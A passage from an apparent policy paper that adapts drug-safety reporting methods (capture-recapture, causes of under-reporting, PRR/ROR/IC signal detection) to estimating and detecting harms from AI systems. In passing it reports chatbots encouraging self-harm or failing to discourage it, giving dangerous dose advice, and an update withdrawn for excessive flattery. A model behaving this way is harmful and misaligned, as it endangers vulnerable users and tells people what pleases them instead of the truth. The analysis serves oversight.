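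Dividing the number of reports by an assumed reporting fraction gives a very uncertain estimate of total harms. If a regulator has 30 reports and believes that 6% of cases are reported, the estimate is 500 harms. At the quartiles of Hazell and Shakir's results, it would be 167 harms (an 18% reporting fraction) or 1,500 (2%), a ninefold range, and half of the results lay outside it. The Australian fraction would give 42 harms and the Canadian one 750.

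Even the correct average reporting rate can give wrong estimates for individual drugs, because the rate differs from drug to drug. Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, searched the records of the university hospital in Angers, France, for sudden kidney damage due to medicines, and compared the cases they found with those in the French reporting database. The two sources together held 468 cases, of which the database held 67, or one in seven. The database held 29.8% of the cases that involved antibiotics but only 10.3% of those that involved a common group of blood pressure drugs. An analyst who multiplied every count by seven would have wrongly concluded that antibiotics were involved in more cases than the blood pressure drugs. The 25 antibiotic reports would have become 175 cases, when there were 84, and the 15 reports on the blood pressure drugs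 would have become 105 cases, when there were 146.

The fraction of reactions that are reported also changes over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a study of twenty years of German reports, lists the influences as how severe and how well known the reaction is, how long the drug has been on sale, who reports it, press attention and changes in the law. It adds that nobody can separate their individual effects on the number of reports. A multiplier measured for one drug in one year is therefore a poor guide to other drugs or years.

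### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Ecologists developed the capture-recapture method to count animals they could not see all at once. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Drug safety researchers do the same with two lists of patients.

Suppose hospital records contain 60 cases of a harm, a reporting system contains 50, and 12 cases are in both. The hospital records then contain 24% of the reported cases (12 of 50). If they also contain 24% of the unreported cases, the total is 60 / 0.24 = 250. The general formula is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 60 × 50 / 12. The two lists contain 98 different cases, so 152 cases are in neither, and the reporting fraction is 50 / 250, or 20%.

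The result is rough because the overlap is only 12. The usual correction for small samples, Chapman's, gives 238 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 142 to 334.

Rolland and colleagues used this method in Angers. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the same kind of kidney damage in Amiens.

| | Angers, 2017–2018 | Amiens, first half of 2019 |
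|---|---|---|
| Cases in hospital records | 460 | 445 |
| Cases in the reporting database | 67 | 36 |
| Cases in both | 59 | 27 |
| Estimated total | 521 | 593 |
| Share reported | 12.9% | 6.1% |

The formula works only if both lists use the same definition of a case, cover the same place and period, and can be matched reliably. An analyst who misses 4 of the 12 matches in the first example estimates 375 cases instead of 250. The lists must also be independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This condition is hard to meet. In Amiens, 27.8% of the patients reported by doctors needed dialysis, compared with 6.9% of the others. If hospital staff also record severe cases more carefully, more cases appear on both lists than would by chance, and the estimated total is too small. The true reporting fractions may then be even lower than 12.9%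 and 6.1%.

### AI incident databases and the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are probably not a suitable pair of lists, because Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the two probably draw on "substantially overlapping" sources. They counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second, along with 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to an incident. The OECD's software takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and a language model sorts them. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named people made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them submit articles they come across. Adding a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, would not help, because all three collect incidents from the public news media, according to *When AI Fails,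 What's Next?* (2026).

Suppose an AI product harms 1,000 people and newspapers cover 100 of the cases. One database picks up 60 of these and the other picks up 50, each at random. About 30 cases will be in both, so the formula gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. This is the correct number of harms in the news, but it leaves out the other 900. If both databases are more likely to include the same prominent stories, so that 40 cases overlap, the estimate falls to 75.

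Poor matching biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can become a separate incident with no match in the other database. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to enter a database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise that AI played a part, and a record has to survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half the cases reaching each filter passed it, 1 in 64 would get through all six. Real pass rates differ greatly between harms. A shocking answer from an American chatbot passes easily, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where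 few people speak English may never be recorded.

Other users of these databases have found similar distortions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that they over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures by AI agents, draws on public disclosures more broadly. However, one research site is its largest source of records, and companies with good disclosure programmes are more visible in it.

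Growth in the counts is equally hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But more people used AI in 2025, and journalists wrote about it more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that press attention inflates such counts, but says an opposite effect is probably stronger, because a single failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, and fewer failures get recorded.

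### The missing estimate for AI

Nobody appears to have published a reporting fraction for AI harms. Mengesha and colleagues write that the databases capture only a fraction of these harms. They don't put a number on it, though one of their case studies comes close. They used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of user numbers to work out how many conversations involved American users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. They arrived at about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The OECD's monitor contained one relevant case for 2024 and three for 2025, after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

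Dividing the number of database entries by the estimate would not give a reporting fraction, because the entries are mostly deaths and injuries, while the estimate counts bad replies, many of which may have hurt nobody. The estimate also assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Still, it suggests that press-based databases are nearly useless for counting this kind of failure. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and providers' own data for harms this private or widespread.

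Surveys can reach people who never told anyone they were harmed. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of Americans had used chatbots for information or advice, and 10% of users said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them. Taken at face value, these figures imply that roughly 15 million American adults were harmed, while the AI Incident Database lists only 1,460 incidents of every kind worldwide. Much of this harm was presumably slight. Adding questions about how badly people were hurt and whom they told would give a direct estimate of the fraction of harms that are reported.

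Providers could estimate under-reporting from their own logs. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of conversations about medicines and find 200 dangerous answers about doses, three of which had led the user to complain. The reporting fraction for that failure would be 1.5%. This method resembles the intensive data collection in the drug studies, but it counts errors instead of injuries. Capture-recapture would need a second, independent list, such as calls to a poisons centre. It would only work if the centre's staff asked callers whether a chatbot had given them the dose, which they have little reason to do at present.

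### Why people do not report

In 1976 William Inman, a British doctor, published the first list of reasons why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) gives a version of the list in which doctors assume that serious reactions are already known, fear a lawsuit, feel guilty about the patient, want to save their cases for publication, don't know how to report, hesitate to report a mere suspicion, or don't care. The list is widely known as the "seven deadly sins", and later writers have revised it.

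*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) sorts the findings of 65 studies using an expanded version of that classification. Age, sex and profession made little difference to whether professionals reported, but knowledge and attitudes mattered in nearly every study. The table pairs the main results with plausible counterparts among users of AI.

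| Reason | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents | Plausible counterpart in a user of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what, where or how to report | 86% | 38% | Does not know that a channel exists, or whose model it was |
| Lethargy, including lack of time | 85% | 33% | Closes the conversation and moves on |
| Complacency: serious reactions are already known | 46% | 29% | Everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes |
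| Diffidence: fear of looking foolish | 45% | 27% | Ashamed of having believed the answer |
| Insecurity about the cause | 34% | 34% | Cannot separate the advice from the decision to follow it |
| No form at hand | 34% | 37% | The app has no way to report a harm |
| Legal worries | 29% | 20% | Does not want strangers to read the conversation |
| Indifference: one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% | One user among hundreds of millions |
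| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% | Got an automatic reply last time |

The share of studies that mention a reason partly reflects what the researchers chose to ask. Only six studies mention a lack of feedback, but in those six an average of 29% of respondents gave it as a reason, about as many as gave complacency. In *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, health workers in Uganda said they had sent in reports on an HIV drug, seen no result and eventually stopped reporting. Nurses in *Perceived barriers to reporting adverse drug events in hospitals* feared that their supervisors would criticise or punish them.

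Patients have more basic reasons for not reporting. In seven surveys that Al Dweik and colleagues reviewed, 75% of people did not know that they could report a side effect (range 44% to 94%). Others thought reporting was the doctor's job, or saw no point once the reaction had passed. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 usable studies, and ignorance was again the most common reason. In the three studies that found a link with education, better-educated people were more likely to report. Two Thai women in *Consumers’ adverse drug event reporting via community pharmacists* did not report because they could not be sure that the medicine was the cause, and one of them also feared that the pharmacist would not believe her.

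All of these reasons could apply to AI, but in drug safety they arise only after somebody has noticed that something is wrong. The woman in Cork knew that she had jaundice. If a model marks down a man's loan application, he knows only that the bank refused him, and a student who learned something false from a chatbot may go on believing it. For harms like these, the reporting fraction among victims is close to zero, and forms and reminders will not raise it because the victims don't know they have anything to report.

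Self-blame probably contributes more to under-reporting for AI than for drugs. A patient takes a tablet on a doctor's instructions, whereas a chatbot user asks the question, reads the answer and decides to act on it. Chatbots routinely carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important answers. The notice is sensible, but it can also make people who are harmed feel that they should have checked. The man in Ghent who took methotrexate every day might well have blamed himself.

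Shame may not stop everyone from reporting harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports through a survey, with a separate questionnaire for people close to the person affected, such as parents, siblings and partners. Respondents were not a random sample, so the reports cannot be used to estimate how common these harms are. They suggest that people will describe very private experiences if asked, and that relatives can report what the person affected cannot or will not.

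### What trials of remedies achieved

Most attempts to increase reporting have targeted health professionals. *Improving the spontaneous reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Routledge and Bracchi, 2023) examined six systematic reviews covering 101 publications. Nearly every study reported success, but few had a low risk of bias, and trials that fail are less likely to be published.

Training works best when healthcare professionals also get materials to use afterwards. The Cochrane review *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) pooled five studies with 21,655 participants. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025) summarises the review's finding that a training session combined with report forms and reminder cards tripled the number of reports (risk ratio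 3.00, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 5.90). Most letters and emails on their own had no effect. The reviewers rated the certainty of the main result as low.

Increases in reporting after educational interventions fade. In *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of a report were 17 times those in the control group four months after workshops, 4.0 times after eight months, 3.5 after twelve and 3.1 after sixteen. In *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues (2015) assigned 2,120 doctors in north-west Spain to group sessions and printed material, with 3,614 others as controls. Reporting rose 2.3-fold in the first four months and returned to normal in the next four. These doctors had reported relatively often before the trial,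 which left less room for improvement. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, a trial at three Israeli medical centres, reporting reached 74 times the control group's level during a campaign of posters, lectures and reminders, then gradually declined.

Such ratios look impressive because the initial reporting rates are so low. In Spain, the rate rose from 28 to 52 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, or about 17 extra reports from 2,120 doctors over four months. If a system receives reports of 6% of harms, tripling that share still leaves 82% unreported.

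Easier forms are a more promising remedy. Routledge and Bracchi describe a review in which electronic reporting increased reports 14-fold on average, although the confidence interval runs from 5 to 33. A separate analysis of hospital information systems found that reports doubled. In a Danish hospital, reports rose more than fivefold, from 2.5 a month, after a dedicated staff member began to fill in the forms for doctors who asked for help. Having the form at hand is not enough. When one hospital made forms easy to find and reminded its staff to use them, reports rose fivefold, but they dropped quickly after the spoken reminders stopped, even though the forms were still there.

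Pharmacists and doctors mostly want reporting to involve less typing. In *Community pharmacists’ knowledge and perspectives of reporting adverse drug reactions in Australia*, 91.8% of pharmacists said that a form filled in automatically from their dispensing software would encourage them to report, while about 65% said the same of payment. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 15 of 20 doctors chose reports generated from the patient record as one of the most important improvements.

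Paying doctors for reports increases reporting immediately, but the effect seems to last only as long as the payments. Junior doctors who received about €3 per report sent in almost 50 times as many over six weeks, from a very low base, and the number fell substantially within six weeks of the last payment. They could also hand their reports to a colleague, so the fee may not explain the whole increase. In northern Sweden, an offer of two lottery tickets per report was followed by a rise from 39 to 62 reports in a year, while the control group stayed at 50. The difference could have been due to chance, and 78% of the doctors who answered a survey thought such rewards improper.

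Few trials have involved the public. A six-week campaign in Scottish pharmacies in 2011 encouraged patients to send Yellow Cards, but patient reports did not increase during the campaign or in the following year. In another study, patients reported significantly more often through the VigiBip app than by the older methods. Opening a system to patients has helped only modestly so far, and Costa and colleagues put patients' share of all reports at 9% in 2014.

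An AI provider can simplify the reporting form more than any hospital can. A button in the app can attach the transcript, the model's version and the time, so the user only has to describe the harm. The provider can also test several designs on random groups of users and learn within weeks which one brings in the most reports of real harm, whereas the Portuguese and Spanish trials took years. As a reminder, the app could ask users a question a week after any advice on doses, but the answers would be solicited reports, so analysts would have to count them separately.

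Paying for reports is riskier for AI than for drugs, because anybody can coax a chatbot into a bad answer and claim a reward, whereas a doctor who invents a patient risks their career. Providers that pay should limit payment to failures they can confirm in their logs. Training people to report requires a group who regularly meet harmed users, and AI has no obvious group of that kind.

### Duties on companies and protection for reporters

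A legal duty to report affects companies and doctors differently. French law obliges health professionals to report serious or unexpected reactions, yet most of the cases in Angers and Amiens went unreported. With many thousands of doctors, an authority cannot easily detect when one fails to report. Drug companies are far fewer, employ staff to handle reporting, and must open their files to inspectors. Most reports in the FDA's database come through companies.

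A company can report only the harms it is told about. Suppose patients or their doctors report 5% of harms to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer forwards 95% of these cases to the regulator. The regulator then receives reports of 4.75% of all harms. Forwarding every case would raise this to 5%, while doubling the share of harms reported to the manufacturer would raise it to 9.5%.

For AI, both stages are weaker. Providers decide which allegations meet the Code's threshold, so they might forward half the cases they hear about, or far fewer. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies that deploy a general-purpose model have no reporting duty under the rules for such models. These companies do have a duty if they use the model in a high-risk system. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York that required AI-specific incident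 reports or even encouraged voluntary ones.

Protection has to address what the reporter fears. Patients and doctors mainly need confidentiality, and American rules restrict the release of their names. Companies fear liability, so under the same rules a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. The Code has a similar clause for AI providers, but such a clause does not by itself keep the facts in a report out of a lawsuit. Aviation offers more protection, because the American regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations when pilots report their own mistakes to a NASA-run programme within ten days. A similar promise might suit engineers at an AI company who notice that a change they made caused harm.

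Employees who report also need protection from their employer. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower law to people who report infringements of the Act, and California's SB 53 protects staff whose work concerns critical safety incidents. Both laws are meant for people who learn of problems through their work. The daughter in Ghent doesn't risk her job by reporting, but she needs to know who will read her father's conversation and whether his insurer could use it against him.

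Companies also have an incentive to discourage reports, because collecting more of them makes a company look worse. *The Agent Incident Registry* cautions against using its counts to compare the risks of different vendors, but journalists and customers may do so anyway. A provider with an easy report button would then appear more dangerous than a competitor with none. Regulators can reduce this incentive by asking providers about their reporting systems and by treating an unusually low number of reports from a large provider as a reason for inspection.

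### Who could stand between user and product

Doctors and pharmacists are useful to drug regulators because they see many patients, recognise what is unusual and are still there the following year. Most people use chatbots without a comparable observer. In a December 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information. Of these, about 72% had used ChatGPT and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider.

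Clinicians are best placed to report injuries to health. The doctor who treated the man in Ghent could have asked why he took his tablets daily. In the EU, that doctor can already report the case to the medicines regulator as a medication error, but the report would be about methotrexate and would mention the chatbot only in the free text, if at all. Adding one question to existing drug report forms, on whether advice from an AI system played a part, would make such cases countable without a new reporting system or a new habit for doctors. The French results suggest that most doctors still would not report them.

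Teachers see the same children every day and could notice that a child has become withdrawn or dependent on an AI system before a parent does. They have no form for reporting this, and few of their observations seem to reach the published record. Every account of the incidents studied in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so a teacher's concern could appear there only if one of them took it up. Schools that already have a member of staff responsible for child protection could make that person responsible for reporting these concerns.

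Security teams have the strongest habit of reporting. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly notify its maker and later publish an advisory. *The Agent Incident Registry* exists because enough of them do this for AI agents. But they report weaknesses and attacks, and have little contact with people who received bad medical advice.

Companies that build products on a model will often hear of a harm first, since most consumers complain to the firm they dealt with. The insurer in Ghent has the transcript, the system prompt and the customer's address. But it also has a business relationship with its supplier and may be partly responsible for the harm, so it can't be relied on to report voluntarily. Providers could require companies to forward such complaints within a few days as a condition of access to the model, much as drug companies write reporting deadlines into contracts with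 their distributors. This would start the provider's own reporting deadline under the Code sooner and more often, which may discourage providers from adding the clause, so the AI Office has reason to ask for it.

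## Detecting signals in incomplete reports

Drug regulators find new side effects by comparing reports with one another, even though they don't know how many harms go unreported or, usually, how many people took each drug. If jaundice makes up 10% of the reports about one antifungal but only 2.5% of the reports about all other drugs, somebody should read the antifungal reports closely. Specialists use the term disproportionality when a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Disproportionality can point to a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating a possible new link between a product and a harm.

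### The two-by-two table

Suppose a regulator holds 10,000 reports of harm from AI models. Of these, 400 concern model A, and 40 of those describe harm H, a dangerous answer about a medicine's dose. The remaining 9,600 reports concern other models, and 240 of them describe H.

| | Harm H | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 (*a*) | 360 (*b*) | 400 |
| Other models | 240 (*c*) | 9,360 (*d*) | 9,600 |
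| Total | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of H among model A's reports, *a*/(*a* + *b*), divided by its share among the other reports, *c*/(*c* + *d*). Here the PRR is 10% divided by 2.5%, or 4.0. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it is (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = (40/360) / (240/9,360) = 4.3. The two ratios are close when H makes up a small part of the reports.

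The information component (IC) compares the number of reports linking a model to a harm with the number expected if the two were unrelated. Model A accounts for 4% of all reports, so it should have about 4% of the 280 reports of H, which is 11.2. It has 40. Analysts add 0.5 to both numbers and take the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so the IC is log₂(40.5/11.7), or about 1.8. An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, and each additional point means the ratio doubles.

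The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists the thresholds analysts use most often. Model A passes all of them.

| Measure | Usual conditions | Model A and harm H |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 4.0, with a chi-square of 77 and 40 reports |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1, and at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) | Lower end 3.1, 40 reports |
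| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | Lower end 1.3 |

Chi-square measures how far the four counts differ from those expected by chance. The confidence interval for the ROR is exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)). Here it runs from 3.1 to 6.2. Small counts make the square root large and the interval wide.

According to *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression of neuroleptic malignant syndrome*, the Dutch national centre uses the reporting odds ratio (ROR) and the European Medicines Agency uses the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) notes that the different measures perform about equally well with suitable thresholds, and that the choice of thresholds affects the result much more than the choice of measure.

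### Why analysts shrink small counts

A single report of a rare harm can produce a high ratio of observed to expected reports. If analysts expect 0.02 reports and receive one, the ratio is 50. They would get the same ratio from 50 reports where they expected one, which is far stronger evidence. Adding 0.5 to both numbers separates the two cases. The single report now gives 1.5/0.52, or about 3, while the 50 reports give 50.5/1.5, or about 34. The adjustment moves every estimate towards 1, which means no association, and has the largest effect where there are few reports.

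The lower end of the interval is stricter still. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* gives the formula as IC − 3.3 × (*n* + 0.5)^−0.5 − 2 × (*n* + 0.5)^−1.5, where *n* is the observed number of reports. For the single report, this is about −2.3, well below the threshold of 0. No pair with only one or two reports can pass, however small the expected number, but three reports can be enough. The formula therefore sets much the same minimum as the three-report rule used with the PRR.

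### When under-reporting cancels out

Under-reporting leaves the ROR unchanged under one condition. Suppose the chance that somebody reports a harm is *m* × *h*, where *m* depends only on the model and *h* only on the type of harm. If *T* stands for the true number of harms in each cell of the table, the reports give

ROR = (*T*_a *m*_A *h*_H × *T*_d *m*_O *h*_O) / (*T*_b *m*_A *h*_O × *T*_c *m*_O *h*_H),

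where the small capitals stand for model A, harm H and "other". Each *m* and each *h* appears once above the line and once below it, so all of them cancel. What remains is (*T*_a × *T*_d) / (*T*_b × *T*_c), the ratio one would get from a complete count.

For example, model A might have an easy-to-use report button that raises its *m* to 0.2, compared with 0.05 for other models. People might also report dosing errors more readily (*h* = 0.5) than other harms (*h* = 0.1). Users would then report 10% of model A's dosing errors, 2% of its other harms, 2.5% of other models' dosing errors and 0.5% of their other harms. The 10,000 reports would represent 400, 18,000, 9,600 and 1,872,000 harms respectively, or 1.9 million in total. The ROR calculated from these true numbers is again 4.3, although 99.5% of the harms went unreported. The PRR is slightly less robust, because *m* cancels out exactly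 but *h* only approximately. In this example, the PRR would be 4.0 when calculated from the reports and 4.3 when calculated from the true numbers.

This explains how regulators can use reports that would give misleading totals if scaled up. In Angers, kidney injuries involving antibiotics were much more likely to appear in the French database than those involving blood pressure drugs. That difference would not distort the ROR if it applied equally to every harm from those drugs.

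Even a perfect ROR measures the mix of a product's harms, not their rate. If a model causes twice as much of every kind of harm as its competitors, its ROR for each kind is 1. Reducing other harms can also create a false alarm. If model A's provider fixes half of the model's other problems and reports of them fall from 360 to 180, the PRR for H rises from 4.0 to 7.3 with no additional dosing errors.

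### Publicity, masking and false reports

Cancellation fails when something changes the reporting of one harm for only one product. Suppose model A is no worse than its competitors. Of its 400 reports, 10 (2.5%) describe H, the same share as for other models, so the true PRR is 1. A newspaper then describes a user who followed model A's advice and took an overdose, and reports of H triple as people who have had similar answers send them in. Model A now has 30 reports of H among 420, or 7.1%, and its PRR is 2.9. This result, with a chi-square of 31, passes the usual thresholds, although the model hasn't changed.

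Drug specialists call this stimulated reporting, meaning a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by more harm. Broader publicity distorts the PRR less. If the story had made users of every model three times as likely to report dosing errors, or had made model A's users report everything three times as often, the PRR would have stayed at 1. Analysts who suspect stimulated reporting can follow the ratio over time, as *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* recommends. The story cannot explain a ratio that was already high before it appeared. A rise after the story proves little either way, because newspapers also write about real faults.

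Masking works in the other direction, hiding a signal when another product has so many reports of a harm that they raise the share against which analysts compare everything else. Suppose the 9,600 reports on other models include 6,000 about model B, of which 1,200 describe H, and 3,600 about the remaining models, of which 90 describe H. The comparison share is then 13.4%, and model A, with H in 10% of its reports, has a PRR of 0.7. Without model B's reports, the comparison share is 2.5% and the PRR is 4.0. Analysts would miss the signal unless they repeated the calculation without the largest source of reports.

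Duplicates matter most for products with few reports. Suppose a small model has 40 reports and one is of H, which is again 2.5%. If the user, his daughter, his doctor, his insurer and a journalist all report that case and nobody notices the duplication, the model has 5 reports of H among 44 and a PRR of 4.5. News-based AI databases are especially prone to duplication. To find the three cases of chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's monitor for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues had to remove duplicates and general stories from 77 matches.

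Organised campaigns can create a signal with a few invented reports. Model A's 10 reports of H among 400 do not form a signal, but 11 invented reports of H would be enough to lift the PRR above 2 and the chi-square above 4. Supporters of a company could also hide a real signal. If model A truly has 40 reports of H among 400, another 400 trivial complaints about its tone or speed would cut the PRR from 4.0 to 2.0. Analysts of AI reports should therefore check that a reported conversation exists in the provider's logs before they count it, at least for small groups of reports that could change a decision.

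### How well the statistics predict confirmed reactions

The best evidence comes from a test on EudraVigilance, the European database of suspected reactions. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) covers 191 products. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 532 reactions to the official information for these products, and the researchers classed 405 as medically important. They then calculated when a simple rule would have flagged each one. The rule required at least three reports and a lower confidence limit for the PRR above 1.

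| Result for the 405 important reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rule flagged the reaction before established methods did | 217 | 53.6% |
| The rule flagged it later | 79 | 19.6% |
| The rule did not flag it in the study period | 109 | 26.9% |

When the rule flagged a reaction earlier, it did so by an average of 2.45 years. Using it meant further evaluation of 1,561 flagged pairs, or 7.2 for each reaction found earlier. That is a reasonable workload for a regulator with trained assessors, who can often dismiss a pair after reading a few reports. But the rule flagged the reaction too late or missed it in nearly half the cases, so it cannot replace other methods, and the researchers recommended using it alongside them. The researchers also could not count reactions that nobody had discovered by 2007.

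Experts disagree somewhat about how closely the size of these ratios matches actual risk. The guideline cites research showing a correlation between disproportionality and the relative risk found in epidemiological studies. It recommends keeping the threshold for the lower confidence limit at 1 and reducing false alarms by requiring more reports, because a higher threshold could miss reactions that raise the risk only modestly. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* describes the correlation as weak to moderate and limited to certain kinds of reaction. On either view, a PRR of 4 doesn't mean that model A's users face four times the risk, and nobody should use these ratios to rank products by safety. The review cites an examination of 100 published drug studies, which found that they often make such mistakes.

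Nobody can yet repeat the European test for AI, because it requires a list of confirmed links between particular models and particular harms. A first list could consist of faults that providers have publicly admitted, such as those that led them to withdraw an update. The guideline advises organisations to measure performance on the database they intend to search, since results vary with the products in it. Until they can do this for AI, thresholds borrowed from medicine are only a starting point.

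### Why the comparison is harder for AI models

Disproportionality depends on the quality of the comparison group. The guideline assumes that the other reports cover a diverse selection of products, most of which have nothing to do with the harm. This is realistic for medicines, because an antifungal, a vaccine and a blood pressure tablet work in different ways. General-purpose models tend to share weaknesses because their developers use overlapping training data and similar methods. If dangerous dosing advice accounts for 10% of the reports about each model, every model has a PRR of 1, which indicates no signal.

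Reports of heart damage from a cancer drug may stand out when compared with reports on all other medicines, but not when compared with reports on other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. A database of AI reports is like a drug database that contains only cancer drugs, so a harm common to many models may not stand out. Analysts could add a broader comparison group, such as complaints about health websites or search engines, if someone collected these on the same form. They can also compare reports about a model with earlier reports about the same model.

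The small number of providers also makes signals harder to detect. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025. If one product supplies 60% of the reports, it dominates the comparison group for every other model and can easily mask their faults. The IC also becomes less sensitive to faults in the dominant product, because the expected number of reports is calculated from all reports, including that product's own. Even if every report of H concerned that product, the observed number would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times the expected number, so the IC could not exceed about 0.7. The PRR and ROR avoid this ceiling because they leave the product's own reports out of the comparison group.

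Models also change within weeks, which makes signals harder to detect. Suppose model A goes through 12 versions in a year and each draws about 33 reports. One faulty version has 3 reports of H, about four times the normal share, and the other eleven versions have 9 between them. Pooling all versions gives 12 reports of H among 400, or 3%, and a PRR of only 1.2. Analysed separately, the faulty version has a PRR of 3.6, but its chi-square of 3.4 misses the usual threshold. Its ROR narrowly passes, so whether the result counts as a signal depends on which rule the analyst chose. The provider may replace the version before more reports arrive, which would limit the damage but leave the cause unknown.

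A faulty update is more like a bad batch of medicine than an ordinary side effect. For manufacturing faults, the guideline suggests watching for sudden changes in the total number of reports on a product. This method doesn't need a comparison group, but publicity, duplicate reports and growth in use can produce the same jump. A provider can correct for growth in use because it knows how many conversations took place each day. The agency had little evidence on how well such methods work for drugs, so the methods need testing before anyone relies on them.

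Unsettled categories weaken all of these methods. Reports of a dangerous dose might be filed under "hallucination", "medical misinformation" or "unsafe advice", and six reports split evenly would put only two in each category, below the minimum of three. Under the guideline, two terms count as synonyms and can be merged if a reporter faced with one patient could not be expected to choose between them. The same test would work for an AI vocabulary, with an ordinary user as the reporter.

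A company that has reports only about its own models can compare those models with each other, but it cannot tell whether a harm is unusual in the industry. This is another reason to pool reports, as drug regulators do.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a reporting system designed from the start to find patterns. People who interact with a particular AI system report experiences they consider harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the AI system behaves, and decides in advance what action certain results would trigger. Bug bounties usually don't fit this design, because companies fix each fault separately instead of combining the reports. Collections such as the AI Incident Database don't fit it either, because they gather news events about any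 AI system and so provide little information about how a particular one behaves.

Three kinds of organisation could run such a system:

- The developer knows when it changed the model and can correct faults directly, but it can also narrow the scope or ignore the results.
- A business customer, such as a hospital that uses AI to write up consultations, can change its own guidelines and press the supplier for improvements.
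- An outside body, such as a regulator or a charity, is independent but knows little beyond what the reports contain, and charities often struggle to pay for such work for long.

An outside regulator that could demand information from developers would avoid much of the third option's weakness. The AI Office has that power but no general channel for reporting harms.

Two American systems show why it matters to analyse reports together as well as respond to each one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accepts complaints from the public and forwards them to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together, although academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the same data. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two federal health agencies, has analysts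 who look for events that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate, rather than trying to settle each person's case.

A system for AI needs both to respond to individual complaints and to look for patterns across them. The man in Ghent who took methotrexate daily would want a reply and perhaps compensation, while other patients would benefit more from an analyst who noticed similar dosing errors elsewhere. The AI Office's complaint tool could end up like the American complaints database unless staff also count and compare the complaints.

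Public outcry sometimes serves as an informal version of the second step. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering after users filled social media with examples. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected almost everyone and was easy to joke about. Examples of a fault that affects only a small group, or that people find embarrassing, are unlikely to spread this way. They acknowledge that a formal system would also have problems, including organised false reports and too few participants. They also say that nobody can tell how serious these problems would be without trying such a system.

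### A test for harmed groups

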